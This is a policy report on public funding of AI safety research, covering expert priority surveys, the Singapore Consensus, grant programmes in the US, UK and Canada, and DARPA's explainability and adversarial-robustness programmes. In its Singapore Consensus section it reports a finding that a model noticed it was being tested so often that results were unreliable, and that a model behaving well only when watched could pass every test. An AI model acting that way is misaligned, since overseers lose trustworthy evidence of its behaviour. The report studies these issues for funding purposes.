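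Respondents preferred practical measurement to theory. Nine of the top fifteen topics involve evaluating, detecting or monitoring harms, while general theory of deep learning takes the bottom three places. Interpretability appears at several points in the ranking. Respondents saw much more promise in checking and using existing methods than in mapping the circuits inside a model, and they disagreed strongly about circuit mapping. A government that names "interpretability" as a priority therefore still has to decide which kinds of interpretability research to fund.

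The survey results for access control show the effect of weights. On importance alone, access control would tie for third, but it came 44th because respondents doubted that $10 million over two years would achieve much. O'Brien and colleagues found the same pattern in several other security topics and recommended larger programmes lasting two to five years for them. A government can afford such programmes more easily than most charities. The survey's two-year horizon also fits federal funding badly, since an agency following the normal budget calendar needs about two years to make its first awards.

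The exact ranks are not very reliable. Only three people rated the importance of the top topic, and all of them gave it a 5. If one of them had given it a 4, the topic would have dropped to third. One respondent also worried that research on this topic would advance dangerous capabilities, a risk the promise score does not account for. The evidence is stronger for tests for hidden abilities, which ranked sixth. That topic received 16 ratings on each question, and respondents agreed about it more closely than about any other topic.

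The other 29 topics received too few ratings to be ranked. They include every topic under fairness, accountability, ethics and privacy. A funder can't tell from the survey whether experts consider this work unimportant, because hardly anyone who studies it replied.

### Newer surveys

Two surveys of 2026 took different approaches. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, considered 68 possible projects for protecting AI systems and defending against AI-assisted attacks. The work was led by Irregular, a company that tests AI systems, and RAND, a policy research organisation. Fourteen experts rated the projects' importance at a workshop, seven others rated the effort each would take, and the researchers counted existing efforts. They combined the results in a formula:

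Cost-effectiveness = average importance ÷ (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))

The added 1 stands for the new project itself. A project with an importance of 40 and an effort of 4 would score 10 if nobody else were working on the problem, but only 2 if four other groups were.

| Project | Importance | Cost-effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| National strategy to deter theft or sabotage of AI | 46.89 | 0.18 |
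| Hardware that protects AI models while they run | 42.73 | 0.02 |
| Methods for auditing AI companies' security | 36.83 | 1.74 |
| Public library of AI security guidance | 8.75 | 2.29 |

The library ranked first for cost-effectiveness because it would be cheap and few others were building one, even though it scored less than a fifth as high as the deterrence strategy on importance. Auditing is the safest choice of the four because it scored well on both measures.

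The importance scores also depend on an unusual scale. The researchers converted ratings of 1 to 5 into −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, so a 5 counts ten times as much as a 4, and a few top ratings can raise a project's score substantially. If ten experts all gave a project a 4, it would score 10. If three of them changed their rating to a 5, it would score 37, roughly the score for auditing.

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks rather than research topics. The experts answered anonymously in three rounds, and between rounds they could read one another's reasons and revise their answers. For the five years from late 2025, they gave the highest expected severity to dangerous AI capabilities, competition between developers, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, and false information. They estimated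 that, without further precautions, 18 of the risks each had a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses.

A funder could use these results to score importance, but they don't show where research would help. Competition between developers, for instance, is mostly a problem of incentives. The IAPS survey listed one topic on limiting concentration of power, but it was among those with too few ratings.

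### When experts rank their own fields

Specialists rated their own specialities in the IAPS survey, and they benefit when funders favour their field. The replies were anonymous, so O'Brien and colleagues could not check how much this conflict of interest affected the results.

If all respondents had exaggerated the importance of their own fields by the same amount, the order of the topics would be unchanged. Some clearly did not exaggerate. The three people who rated the importance of the last-placed topic had chosen its category as matching their expertise, yet on average they disagreed that solving its problems would significantly reduce severe harm. The bias distorts the ranking more if researchers in some fields are more enthusiastic about their own work than researchers in others. For example, researchers who design tests might have more faith in testing than theorists have in theory.

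Commercial interests raise a similar problem in the security survey. Irregular sells red-teaming and auditing, and projects in both areas ranked among the three most cost-effective. Gekker and colleagues disclosed this conflict, and RAND gave the disclosure to independent reviewers before they assessed the work. Workshop participants, not the authors, supplied the importance ratings, but half of the participants came from industry, and Irregular's staff helped design the process.

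Agreement between surveys is weaker evidence than it seems, because the field is small and some of the same people contribute to more than one. Buck Shlegeris, a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research, gave feedback on the IAPS survey and co-wrote the security survey. Stephen Casper helped lead the writing of the 2026 Singapore Consensus and co-wrote the study of 24 risks.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that future surveys ask respondents for their fields and include the answers in the analysis. A funder could then compare ratings from people who work on a topic with ratings from people who don't. It could also divide the questions between groups, as Gekker and colleagues did. Researchers can judge well how hard a problem is, but regulators, hospitals and security officials may be better judges of which results they need. The IAPS survey included few such people, and only one respondent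 reported working mainly for a government.

### The Singapore Consensus

The Singapore Consensus lists agreed research priorities but does not score them. Its drafters started from the International AI Safety Report and research agendas from companies and public bodies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, the UK's AI testing institute and NIST. More than 100 people from 11 countries discussed the draft at a conference in Singapore on 26 April 2025. According to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), the drafters then revised it over several rounds of comments to keep the points of broad agreement.

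The 2025 version had three parts, which follow an AI system from design to use:

- Risk assessment covers ways to measure how likely and how severe harm would be, including tests of AI models and audits by outsiders.
- Development covers specifying what a system should do, building it to do that, and verifying the result.
- Control covers monitoring a system in use and stopping or correcting it when it goes wrong.

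A second conference in May 2026, with participants from 13 countries, led to a fourth part on societal resilience, which means preparing society for failures and misuse that the other measures don't prevent. Casper and colleagues added it because incidents had multiplied despite efforts to prevent them. Their examples include screening orders for synthetic DNA, patching software faster and sharing reports of serious incidents.

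The 2026 version also gives more attention to models that recognise when somebody is testing them. Apollo Research, an AI testing organisation, found that Claude 4.6 mentioned being tested so often that the results were not reliable evidence of how it would behave outside tests. This affects funding for every kind of behavioural test, because a model that behaves well only during tests could pass them all.

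Drafters who have to agree on a text can add a topic more easily than remove one, so the result doesn't show funders what to cut when money runs short. But it can show them which research rival countries and companies could safely share. Casper and colleagues call these "areas of mutual interest" and compare them to the safety information that Boeing and Airbus exchange. Shared thresholds for unacceptable risk are one example. A government worried about helping foreign competitors could fund such work with less hesitation.

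### Topics proposed for the US plan

The 2025 request for comments drew replies from a much wider group. NITRD's *Comments received in Response To Request for Information* collects 333 of them, including those from IAPS, CNAS and ITIF. Twelve days after comments closed, Kraprayoon (2025) made proposals for the same national plan in *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies*, a memo for the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). The table compares their main recommendations, and its second column lists those in IAPS's *Response to OSTP RFI*.

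| Topic | IAPS | FAS memo | CNAS | ITIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing AI models | Yes | Yes | Yes, with standards | Only to link design to performance |
| Interpretability | No | No | Yes | No |
| Security of AI hardware and infrastructure | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Groups of interacting AI agents | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Monitoring rival countries' AI | Yes | No | No | No |
| Performance in everyday use | No | No | Partly, as reliability | Yes |
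| Better data for AI | No | No | No | Yes |
| Social effects | No | No | No | Inequality in data |

Only testing appears in some form in all four lists. The IAPS survey and the FAS memo also both include security and AI agents, but they are not independent, because Kraprayoon co-wrote the survey. CNAS was closer to traditional technical safety, emphasizing reliable systems that people can understand.

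ITIF's list differs most from the others. It includes research on synthetic data, which AI models generate and developers use for training. ITIF cited an estimate that developers could use up high-quality public text between 2026 and 2032, so learning to mix synthetic and real data safely would help them keep improving their models. A funder worried about the risks of more capable models would rate the topic lower for that reason.

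None of the four organisations made AI's effects on jobs or democracy a main topic, and ITIF treated fairness mainly as one aspect of performance. Hundreds of organisations responded, so others may well have focused on jobs or democracy.

Kraprayoon proposed that agencies move 5% to 10% of their AI research funding to security and assurance. Applied to all federal AI research in FY 2024, that would be $149 million to $298 million, compared with the estimated $57 million to $266 million that already went to safety. Kraprayoon also wanted OSTP and NSF to publish a yearly survey of which problems matter most, which would keep priorities more current than a plan updated every three years.

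### Two calls from 2026

A week after the White House left AI safety out of its FY 2028 research priorities, staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta appealed to the US government in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that companies may be close to automating AI research and that capabilities could then outrun people's ability to control them. They asked the US to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing this work. Stan (2026) reported the letter on 28 July in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*. The letter later listed 1,171 signatories, including Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist.

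The letter doesn't list the tools or their cost. Judging by Casper and colleagues' priorities, the tools might include measures of how far AI has automated AI research, and hardware that lets a company or country prove it is keeping a promise without revealing trade secrets. Such tools would count as neglected, because the signatories say that competition discourages any one company from slowing down alone. Their tractability is less certain. In the IAPS survey, hardware for monitoring and verification ranked 49th, and the seven people who rated it disagreed strongly.

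In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argued in November that alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) should be only one of many kinds of defence, and called resilience "the most neglected component today". They expect the pace of human and organisational change to limit AI's effects more than the pace of progress in capabilities.

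Few safety papers study people or systems in use, which gives their claim some support, as does the new fourth part of the Singapore Consensus. But they made the claim while announcing a nonprofit to pursue their approach, so the objection about experts and their own fields also applies to them. Some resilience work also falls under public health or cybersecurity budgets, so a count of AI safety papers would miss it.

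The two calls would lead a funder to different projects. Tools for pacing are most valuable if AI research is about to accelerate sharply, while faster software patching and better incident reporting are useful even if it isn't. But both groups need to know how much AI is speeding up its own development. The letter's signatories would need to measure this to decide when to slow down, and Kapoor and colleagues want evidence on whether AI can keep improving itself. The IAPS survey included tests of AI's ability to do AI research, but too few experts rated the topic for it to be ranked.

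## Competitive grants from science agencies

Once a government has chosen its research topics, it usually funds university work on them through competitive grants. The winners work for several years with little supervision. This arrangement suits questions that nobody can promise to answer by a given date.

The most complete American example of a competitive grant programme for AI safety is Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, a $20 million NSF programme that took applications in 2023 and 2024. NSF ran it with two linked charities, Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025).

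### What applicants had to show

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) published its call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, on 27 February 2023, three months after the release of ChatGPT. A learning-enabled system is any system that includes machine learning, such as a self-driving car or a medical diagnosis tool. NSF wanted research on both obvious failures, such as crashes, and silent ones. Its examples of silent failures were a system that is overconfident in unfamiliar conditions and one that competently pursues an objective nobody intended. The second is close to what AI safety researchers call misalignment.

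Michael Littman of NSF told Federal News Network that software should stay safe as it adapts to new data, not only on the day it goes into use. Developers usually test a machine learning system on a fixed set of cases, which gives little assurance about rare events. To be 95% confident that a self-driving system fails on no more than one trip in a million, testers would need about three million trips without a failure, because the number required is roughly 3 divided by the failure rate. Even then, the result would hold only for conditions like those in the test.

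NSF therefore asked for evidence from analysis or mathematical proof as well as from experiments. Each proposal needed four labelled sections, and NSF would return it without review if one was missing:

- **Components:** which parts of the system learn, and why they are appropriate.
- **Rationale:** what safety means for the whole system, in plain language, and why it matters there.
- **Safety Plan:** which conditions the safety claim depends on, and how to measure whether the system meets it.
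- **Validation:** how the team would check its methods through simulation, prototypes and work with actual systems.

NSF also tried to keep out work that was only nominally about safety. It excluded projects that applied existing machine learning methods without studying matters such as robustness or rare failures, and projects that would make a system safer mainly by making it more accurate on standard tasks such as image classification.

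The last exclusion, of research on securing systems against adversaries, is harder to defend. It would probably have made a study of how users bypass a chatbot's safeguards through conversation ineligible. NSF has other programmes for cybersecurity, which may explain the exclusion. But the same weakness can cause an accident or help an attacker, and two years later the programme's researchers made attacks and defences one of the four main subjects of their workshop.

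### Eligibility, review and reporting

Only American universities, colleges and certain non-profit research organisations could apply. Nobody could take part in more than one proposal per deadline or hold a senior role on more than two awards, which stopped a few well-known researchers from taking most of the money.

NSF offered "Foundation" grants of up to $800,000 for up to three years and "Synergy" grants of up to $1.5 million for up to four years. Synergy teams had to experiment on an actual learning-enabled system. NSF expected to make up to five Foundation and four Synergy awards at each deadline, which at the maximum sizes would cost all of the $10 million available.

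Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant to NSF for the programme, a quarter of the planned total. The charities' staff could observe the review process and read reviews with the reviewers' names removed, but NSF ran the process and chose the winners. No employee of either charity could join a proposal, even as an unpaid collaborator. The donors probably had the most influence before the review began, since NSF described the programme as building on the three organisations' joint goals.

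NSF prohibited voluntary cost sharing, so a rich university could not improve its chances by offering to pay part of the cost. Under the July 2026 priorities memo, agencies are to favour projects in which outside partners pay a meaningful share of the cost. Safe Learning-Enabled Systems shows that an agency can get private money for the whole programme without making each applicant find a sponsor.

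An NSF programme officer reads each proposal, usually with three to ten outside experts. They judge its intellectual merit (how much it would advance knowledge) and its broader impacts (how much it would benefit society). In this case they also judged the four safety sections. The programme officer recommends to a division director whether to fund the proposal, and a separate office then checks the finances and issues the award. NSF aims to tell applicants within six months whether it has declined their proposals or recommended them for funding.

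Grant winners report to NSF once a year and again within 120 days of the end of the grant. They also write a summary for the public, which NSF posts exactly as they submit it. If they miss a report, NSF delays their later funding and any new proposals. These rules do not require anyone outside the funded team to check that a claimed safety guarantee holds.

### What NSF funded

NSF announced the first awards at the end of October 2023, about five months after the deadline. *NSF invests $10.9M in the development of safe artificial intelligence technologies* lists 11 projects, two more than NSF had planned, averaging about $991,000 each.

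| Main subject | Projects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Robots, vehicles and other autonomous systems | 4 | Princeton: a monitor that watches a robot's actions and intervenes when necessary |
| General methods for safer learning | 4 | Wisconsin–Madison: detecting data unlike anything the system has learned from |
| Generative AI | 2 | Harvard: mathematical assurance that systems like ChatGPT keep to their intended behaviour |
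| Power grids | 1 | Virginia Tech and Berkeley: stress tests for rare events |

In one of the vehicle projects, University of Virginia researchers planned to generate rare but realistic road situations, find those in which self-driving software failed, and improve the software to prevent the same failures. Another team, from Nebraska and Augusta, planned to test its verification tools on small self-driving cars, according to the abstract of its NSF award, *Foundations of Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Assessment of Learning-enabled Systems*.

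These are safety projects by any ordinary definition, but they fit Open Philanthropy's purpose only loosely. It made its grant under the heading of potential risks from advanced AI, and only two of the 11 projects were mainly about generative AI. The charity may have accepted this because methods for monitoring a robot could later help with more general systems. The mix of projects is also unsurprising because the call asked for precise, checkable definitions of safety, and a collision can be defined exactly, while deception by a chatbot is much harder to define.

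The second round included at least one project on large language models. *Improving the safety of LLM foundation models* (Adams, 2024) describes an $800,000 award to Han Zhao and Tong Zhang at the University of Illinois. They wanted to replace some human ratings of AI answers with measures a computer can calculate. One measure would detect a model that contradicts itself when a user asks the same thing twice. NSF made about nine awards in the second round if it spent the remaining $9.1 million of its budget on awards of the same average size as in the first.

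### What came of the programme

It is too early to judge most of the results. The first three-year grants were due to end around autumn 2026, so their final reports would be due in early 2027, and four-year projects from the second round can run into 2028. NSF also set a demanding test of success: developers of future systems should be able to explain why their systems are safe and support this with rigorous evidence.

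The researchers assessed the state of the field at a workshop at the University of Pennsylvania in February 2025. The workshop report, *Science of Safe AI* (Alur, Păsăreanu, Durrett and colleagues, 2025), found that the field had no single definition of safety. Some participants used the word to mean that a drone does not hit the ceiling, others that a system resists attack, and others that people can understand its reasoning. A model that reaches the right answer for the wrong reasons would meet only some of these definitions.

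They also acknowledged weaknesses in the programme's preferred methods. Formal verification, which uses mathematics to prove that a system meets a specification, gives the strongest assurance, but it is hard to apply to large systems. Alur and colleagues report that researchers struggle to prove useful limits on the behaviour of large language models. Statistical guarantees are easier to obtain, but they can miss rare failures and may not hold when conditions change. The evidence NSF asked for in 2023 was therefore still unobtainable in 2025 for the systems that worry AI safety researchers most.

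Most of the programme's researchers came from control theory, formal methods and the study of software-controlled machines. The organisers invited specialists in language models and machine learning theory to add the missing expertise. A safety programme may have to build its own research community in this way, and two rounds of grants are probably only enough to start one.

Alur and colleagues called for a research programme on AI safety, arguing that industry gives safety less attention because it is hard to turn into revenue. Researchers who depend on grants stand to gain from that conclusion, though it is consistent with the economic argument for public funding. NSF's original call for proposals covered only FY 2023 and FY 2024, and the agency now lists the programme as archived. Zhao and Zhang had planned to ask NSF for further support, but without a dedicated programme they would have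 to compete under a more general call.

### A trustworthy AI institute and shared computers

NSF also funds larger centres, the National AI Research Institutes. One of these, the Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law and Society (TRAILS), began in May 2023 with $20 million, as much as NSF budgeted for both rounds of Safe Learning-Enabled Systems. The University of Maryland leads it. According to Scientific Computing World, NIST shares the cost. This links the standards agency to university research on trust.

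TRAILS works on trustworthy algorithms, on helping people make sense of AI systems, and on ways to govern AI that involve the public. UMIACS's *TRAILS AI Institute Announces Second Round of Seed Funding* reports that TRAILS also makes small grants of its own. Such grants let an institute start a new project without waiting for NSF to issue another call for proposals. But a few member universities control the money for years, so a researcher elsewhere with a better idea may be unable to get any of it.

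NSF started a pilot of the National AI Research Resource in January 2024 with other agencies and technology companies, to give researchers computing time, data and AI models. The first call was for work on safe, secure and trustworthy AI. Its aims included testing AI systems, making them more reliable and interpretable, and reducing their vulnerability to attack. The Drexel Magazine article *Matthew Stamm and Edward Kim* describes one of the first projects, which used brain-inspired machine learning to make large language models easier to understand and oversee.

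The resource is far too small for work on the scale of the leading companies. In 2023 a federal task force proposed $2.6 billion over six years for a full version, or about $433 million a year. That is 0.4% of the $109.1 billion that American firms invested in AI in 2024. Even the full version would be too small to train a new frontier model, though it would suit tests of existing models and experiments on smaller ones. Bills such as the CREATE AI Act would authorize the resource permanently, but the computers would still depend on yearly appropriations.

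### Britain's Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute, the British government's AI testing body, launched the Alignment Project on 30 July 2025 with just over £15 million. It funds research on making AI systems follow human intentions and remain under human control. By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. Other partners include Microsoft, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, several charities, and public bodies from Britain, Canada and Australia, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

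The first round drew more than 800 applications from 42 countries. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, staff shortlisted 101 and funded 60, about 7.5% of applications. The average award was about £450,000. Funding the whole shortlist at that average would have cost about £45 million, which roughly indicates how much more alignment research the fund could have supported at once if the unfunded shortlisted projects were good enough.

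The British rules differ from NSF's in almost every respect. A university, start-up, non-profit or independent team anywhere in the world could apply. Applicants first sent a short expression of interest. Those on the shortlist then spent four weeks improving their proposals with an expert from the UK AI Security Institute or its partners, and a panel that did not include that expert assessed the proposals. Winners could get cloud computing as well as cash. The institute's *How to apply* sets a default grant length of one year, with payment monthly in arrears once the team has reported on its milestones. A small non-profit may be unable to pay salaries while it waits, so the institute allows one advance payment in exceptional cases.

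Companies also have a larger role in the British fund than the charities had at NSF, because each British funder may review and score applications by its own criteria. The funding shares are similar. OpenAI supplied about 21% of the British fund, and Open Philanthropy's $5 million was 25% of the American programme's budget. An AI developer that scores applications could favour research that helps its products or give low marks to research that might embarrass it, though there is no public evidence that any company has done so. Pooled funding also has an advantage, since the government gets more research for its money and companies pay for work they do not entirely control.

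| | Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, first round | Alignment Project, first round | Canada's first Catalyst grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | $10.9 million | about £27 million | C$1.0 million |
| Projects | 11 | 60 | 10 |
| Average award | $991,000 | £450,000 | C$100,000 |
| Usual length | up to three or four years | one year | one year |
| Role of outside donors | Observe the review | May score applications | None in the selection rules |

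In February 2026 the British government promised a second round of grants that summer. By August the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* described a similar programme in 2026 as "unlikely", though the institute expected to offer other academic grants. It gave no reason for the change. Researchers who had spent the spring preparing an application had to look for other funding, and those with one-year grants could not count on a second round when their funding ended.

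### Canada's programme

Canada leaves the choice of projects to a body outside government. It set aside C$50 million over five years for the Canadian AI Safety Institute, according to the Government of Canada's *Securing Canada’s Global AI Advantage*, and awarded C$27 million to the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), an independent research charity, to run a grant programme.

CIFAR's first grants were small, with ten projects receiving C$100,000 each in June 2025 (Brooks, 2025, *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program*). Two larger networks received C$700,000 each over two years, one for work on AI-made evidence in court and the other for work on AI systems that treat dialects unequally. These 12 awards account for all of the C$2.4 million reported for the first year (Davidson, 2026, *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada*).

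Lowey (2025) reports in *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers* that the programme's directors initially wanted to focus on known and emerging risks rather than on the possibility that a far more intelligent AI might threaten human survival. But CIFAR also backed the Alignment Project, which is mainly about advanced systems, from its launch in July 2025. In February 2026, it gave four Canadian teams C$165,000 each for one year under that project, with computing resources and a possible second year.

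One of the four, led by Bei Jiang at the University of Alberta, addresses the problem illustrated by the three million car trips. Some language model failures are too rare for ordinary testing to find, so nobody can compare two models on them or set a standard. Brooks (2026), in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*, explains that Jiang plans to borrow statistical methods that other fields use for rare events. An oversight body could use the results directly. The work needs more statistical skill than computing power, so a modest grant may be enough.

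In March 2026 CIFAR added eight projects in the social sciences and humanities, for just over C$1 million in total. *CIFAR awards over $1M to support sociotechnical challenges in AI safety* (Davidson, 2026) lists studies of how repeated conversations with a chatbot change political attitudes, how AI's displays of empathy affect medical judgement, and how to certify AI for professional work. Most safety papers lack this kind of research on people. By then, announced awards totalled about C$4 million, or 15% of the C$27 million. CIFAR also invited proposals for up to three more networks that spring.

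In September 2026, Canada announced C$150 million for LawZero, a Montreal non-profit, and Germany added €100 million (Yoon, 2026, *Canada is investing $150M to make AI safer. Will it work?*). Canada's share is more than five times the CIFAR programme's entire budget.

LawZero is developing Scientist AI, in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. It trains the checker to have as little agency as possible, to reduce the risk of deception. Building a new kind of AI model takes a large team and a lot of computing power, which separate C$100,000 grants could not provide. But most of the money will have gone to one idea if the design fails, whereas the failure of one of the 24 CIFAR projects would not stop the others.

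### Small awards and slow decisions

Even a generous academic grant buys little AI research. An NSF Foundation project can receive up to $267,000 a year. Universities take some of this for overheads such as buildings and administration, and NSF set no special limit on how much. If overheads add 55% to the direct costs, about $172,000 a year remains. That could support a few doctoral students or perhaps two experienced researchers, with little left for computers. In Canada, a C$100,000 grant may have to support two postdoctoral researchers for a year.

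Small grants still make sense for theory, statistics and trying out ideas that may not work. They also spread the risk. An agency that wants experiments on large models needs to provide computing time too, as Britain and Canada do, or make fewer, larger awards.

The British institute planned a much faster review than NSF's, expecting to decide on full applications eight to ten weeks after the first deadline. But it announced the awards 163 days after that deadline, compared with about 158 days for NSF's first round. Applicants in both countries may have heard privately before then, so these figures may overstate review time. Still, they suggest that a two-stage process with outside partners can take much longer than planned.

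Smaller grants can move faster. The UK AI Security Institute's *Grants* describes a separate Challenge Fund for projects of £50,000 to £200,000. The planned process takes eight to ten weeks from the first application to the decision. An agency could use a fund like this for urgent questions, such as whether a newly released model has a dangerous ability, and leave longer studies to ordinary grants.

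### Too few reviewers

Careful review uses a lot of expert time. At NSF's minimum of three outside reviewers each, 800 applications would need 2,400 reviews. The British institute avoided most of this work by scheduling only a week to screen the short applications and saving its expert reviewers for the 101 that remained. This was efficient, but quick screening favours ideas that are easy to explain and teams the screeners already know.

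In a small field, the best reviewers are often applicants or their colleagues. Yoshua Bengio, for example, sits on the Alignment Project's advisory board and founded LawZero, which won a grant from the project. This shows how hard it is to find leading experts with no stake in the outcome, though it is not evidence of favouritism, because a panel and the funders made the decisions. Reviewers from neighbouring fields have fewer conflicts of interest, but they may not notice when a proposal repeats old work or rests on an assumption that AI safety researchers have abandoned.

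### Other research under a safety label

When an agency funds safety research, researchers have a reason to describe their existing work as safety research. Sometimes that description is accurate. Control engineers, for example, studied how to keep machines within safe limits long before AI safety was a field, and NSF deliberately recruited them.

Some grants are harder to classify as safety research. One of CIFAR's four alignment grants supports Yonatan Kahn, a physicist who will generate artificial data to study how AI models learn and how their performance changes with size. The work could help predict what larger models will be able to do, a topic that respondents to the IAPS survey considered the most promising. But a general machine learning programme could equally have funded it, and its results might help developers build larger models.

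A Stanford project in the British fund raises the same problem more directly. The researchers want to make AI training more predictable so that developers can steer it towards safer results. They will also test whether a change to the model's design speeds up training and improves performance. It may be impossible to separate the two aims, but a reviewer should ask how much of the benefit would go to safety.

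NSF's exclusions are a reasonable defence against applicants relabelling other research as safety research, because they require applicants to define safety and plan how to test it. They work best for robots and vehicles, where safety is most clearly defined. For language models, a funder could instead ask applicants which decision about a system their results would change, and what result would lead a cautious developer not to release it.

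### Grants that end early

Agencies can cancel grants they have already awarded. In April 2025 NSF began terminating grants that it decided no longer matched its priorities, particularly those for work on diversity, equity and inclusion or on misinformation. It ended more than 1,000 within a few weeks. NSF argued that its programmes should create opportunities for all Americans without favouring some groups, and that research on misinformation could be used to restrict lawful speech. Critics answered that expert reviewers had already judged the projects on their merits, and that stopping them partway wasted what the government had spent.

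Both categories overlap with AI research. A study of bias in hiring software could fall into the first, and a study of AI-made political videos into the second. Work on interpretability or robustness was less exposed, and the White House endorsed research on both that July.

Following earlier instructions could also hurt researchers. NSF's 2023 call listed the full participation of women and underrepresented groups in science among the benefits a project might bring. Zhao and Zhang accordingly planned a graduate course on trustworthy AI for students from underrepresented groups. Two years later, language like this could count against a project whose main subject was the reliability of language models.

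Some researchers lost funding because of where they worked. NSF terminated a large number of grants at Harvard in May 2025 and suspended about 300 at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), that summer, during disputes over the administration's accusations that the universities tolerated antisemitism. Federal judges later ruled against both actions. Harvard and UCLA had each led one of the 11 projects in NSF's first safety round. A funder can reduce this risk by funding work on a subject at several universities, but that does not help the students on a project that stops.

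Federal rules already let an agency end a grant that no longer serves its priorities, if the law and the grant's terms allow it. An executive order of August 2025 went further, directing OMB to require that discretionary grants permit termination "for convenience", even if the recipient has done nothing wrong. A rule OMB proposed in 2026 would widen the grounds for termination across the government, but Congress has blocked it for now.

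The administration argues that elected officials should be able to stop paying for work they consider wasteful or contrary to the national interest. Government contracts commonly include clauses that allow this. There is also a good argument for such clauses in AI research, where a new model can make a three-year study pointless after one year, and an agency could spend the remaining money on better work.

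However, researchers need to know that they can finish their projects. If an agency ended 5% of its grants each year, a four-year project would have about a 19% chance of stopping early, and a doctoral student working on it would be risking a degree. The threat of termination could also discourage research that might embarrass the government, such as tests of an AI system that an agency has just bought. Britain's milestone payments are a narrower way to stop bad projects, since the funder can withhold money when a team fails to deliver what it promised.

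## Directed programmes with technical milestones

Britain borrows its milestone payments from another way of funding research, the directed programme. A programme manager at the funding agency starts by choosing a technical goal and issuing a call for proposals. Several teams win contracts to try different methods, a separate team tests the results, and the manager can stop paying a team that misses its milestones. A science agency gives applicants much more say in choosing goals and relies on other scientists to rank their ideas.

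DARPA is the best-known funder of this kind. Its programmes typically last three to five years under a single manager, according to Granted AI (2026), a blog for grant applicants. One person can decide faster than a panel and back an idea most reviewers would reject, but a poor choice of goal affects every team in the programme.

The threat to stop funding can be weaker than it sounds. *DARPA seeks high-assurance artificial intelligence proposals under CLARA program*, in Military & Aerospace Electronics, reports that DARPA will pay CLARA teams for reaching milestones. These include submitting reports and attending joint events as well as giving demonstrations, so a team could earn part of its money without showing that its method works.

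### Explainable AI

DARPA began planning its Explainable AI programme in 2015, when the most accurate AI systems were often the hardest to explain. DARPA wanted to help people who act on a system's advice, such as an intelligence analyst deciding whether to investigate something the system has flagged. The call for proposals already included test problems, a schedule and milestones when Gunning (2016) presented it to possible applicants in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*.

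The research ran from May 2017 to 2021. Eleven teams built systems that could explain themselves, a twelfth studied the psychology of explanation, and the Naval Research Laboratory handled the evaluation. Charles River Analytics, which led one of the teams, valued its four-year contract at nearly $8 million. Twelve contracts of that size would total about $96 million, though the others may have been smaller.

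DARPA originally planned a contest. After 18 months of demonstrations, the teams would spend 30 months testing their methods on one of two common problems, one in data analysis and the other in the control of autonomous systems. DARPA dropped this plan because it decided that it would learn more by trying many methods on many problems. This gave it a broader view of the field but made it harder to tell which method was best. The evaluators developed a system for scoring the design of each team's user studies, so a high score showed that the experiment was sound but not necessarily that the explanation was good.

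About 12,700 people took part in these studies, some 1,900 of them under a researcher's supervision. Turek, in *Explainable AI (XAI)*, who managed the programme from 2019, lists the main findings:

- People preferred systems that explained their decisions to systems that gave only the decisions.
- Explanations improved people's performance only if the task was hard enough for them to need help.
- Explanations were more helpful when the AI was wrong, and particularly valuable in unusual cases.
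- The mental effort of interpreting an explanation could make people perform worse.
- People trusted a system much more if they could also give it advice and change its behaviour.

The third finding matters most for oversight, because a supervisor's main job is to catch mistakes. The findings on preference and trust are less reassuring, since people can like and trust a system that is often wrong.

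In a project by Rutgers University and GE Healthcare, an AI system looked for collapsed lungs in medical images and explained its answers by showing similar examples. Radiologists could predict the system's answer better than they could identify the condition. They had learned how the system behaved, which would help them supervise it, but the result does not show that they made better diagnoses.

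Explanation methods also made some systems more capable. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, compared the parts of an image that led to a decision with the evidence the system had used in training. They used this comparison to correct doubtful answers, raising accuracy on a set of bird photographs from 82.3% to 85.0% and removing about 15% of the errors. This is a small example of the overlap between safety and capability that worries critics of safety grants.

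### Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception

DARPA's second programme, Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), dealt with deliberate attempts to fool AI systems. The programme's announcement (DARPA, 2019) gave the example of an altered stop sign that an AI system mistook for a 45 mph speed limit sign. Existing defences protected against particular attacks their designers had specified in advance, and DARPA wanted a new generation of defences. Intel and the Georgia Institute of Technology led one of the teams in a four-year effort.

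Defences of this kind are hard to judge because their scores depend on which attacks the testers try. Suppose an image classifier is 90%, 85% and 80% accurate under three attacks. Its worst result is 80%, but a fourth attack could lower that to 30%. Adding attacks can lower the worst result but never raise it, so a team that tests its own defence against a few familiar attacks will tend to overrate it.

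GARD researchers therefore built a shared test platform, Armory. Teams could use it to run their defences against known attacks, change the scenario and check whether the results still held (DARPA, 2021). Armory drew its attacks from an existing software library, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, which GARD researchers also improved. The programme also had a public set of test images, with examples of physical patches that confuse AI systems. The programme's manager said these tools were meant to help researchers understand how their ideas really work and avoid common mistakes (ExecutiveGov, 2021).

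In March 2024, DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* reported that DARPA had passed defences from its GARD programme to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. The handover gave the work an owner after the programme ended, which few university grants do. It does not measure how well the defences protect military systems in use.

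### How the methods have fared

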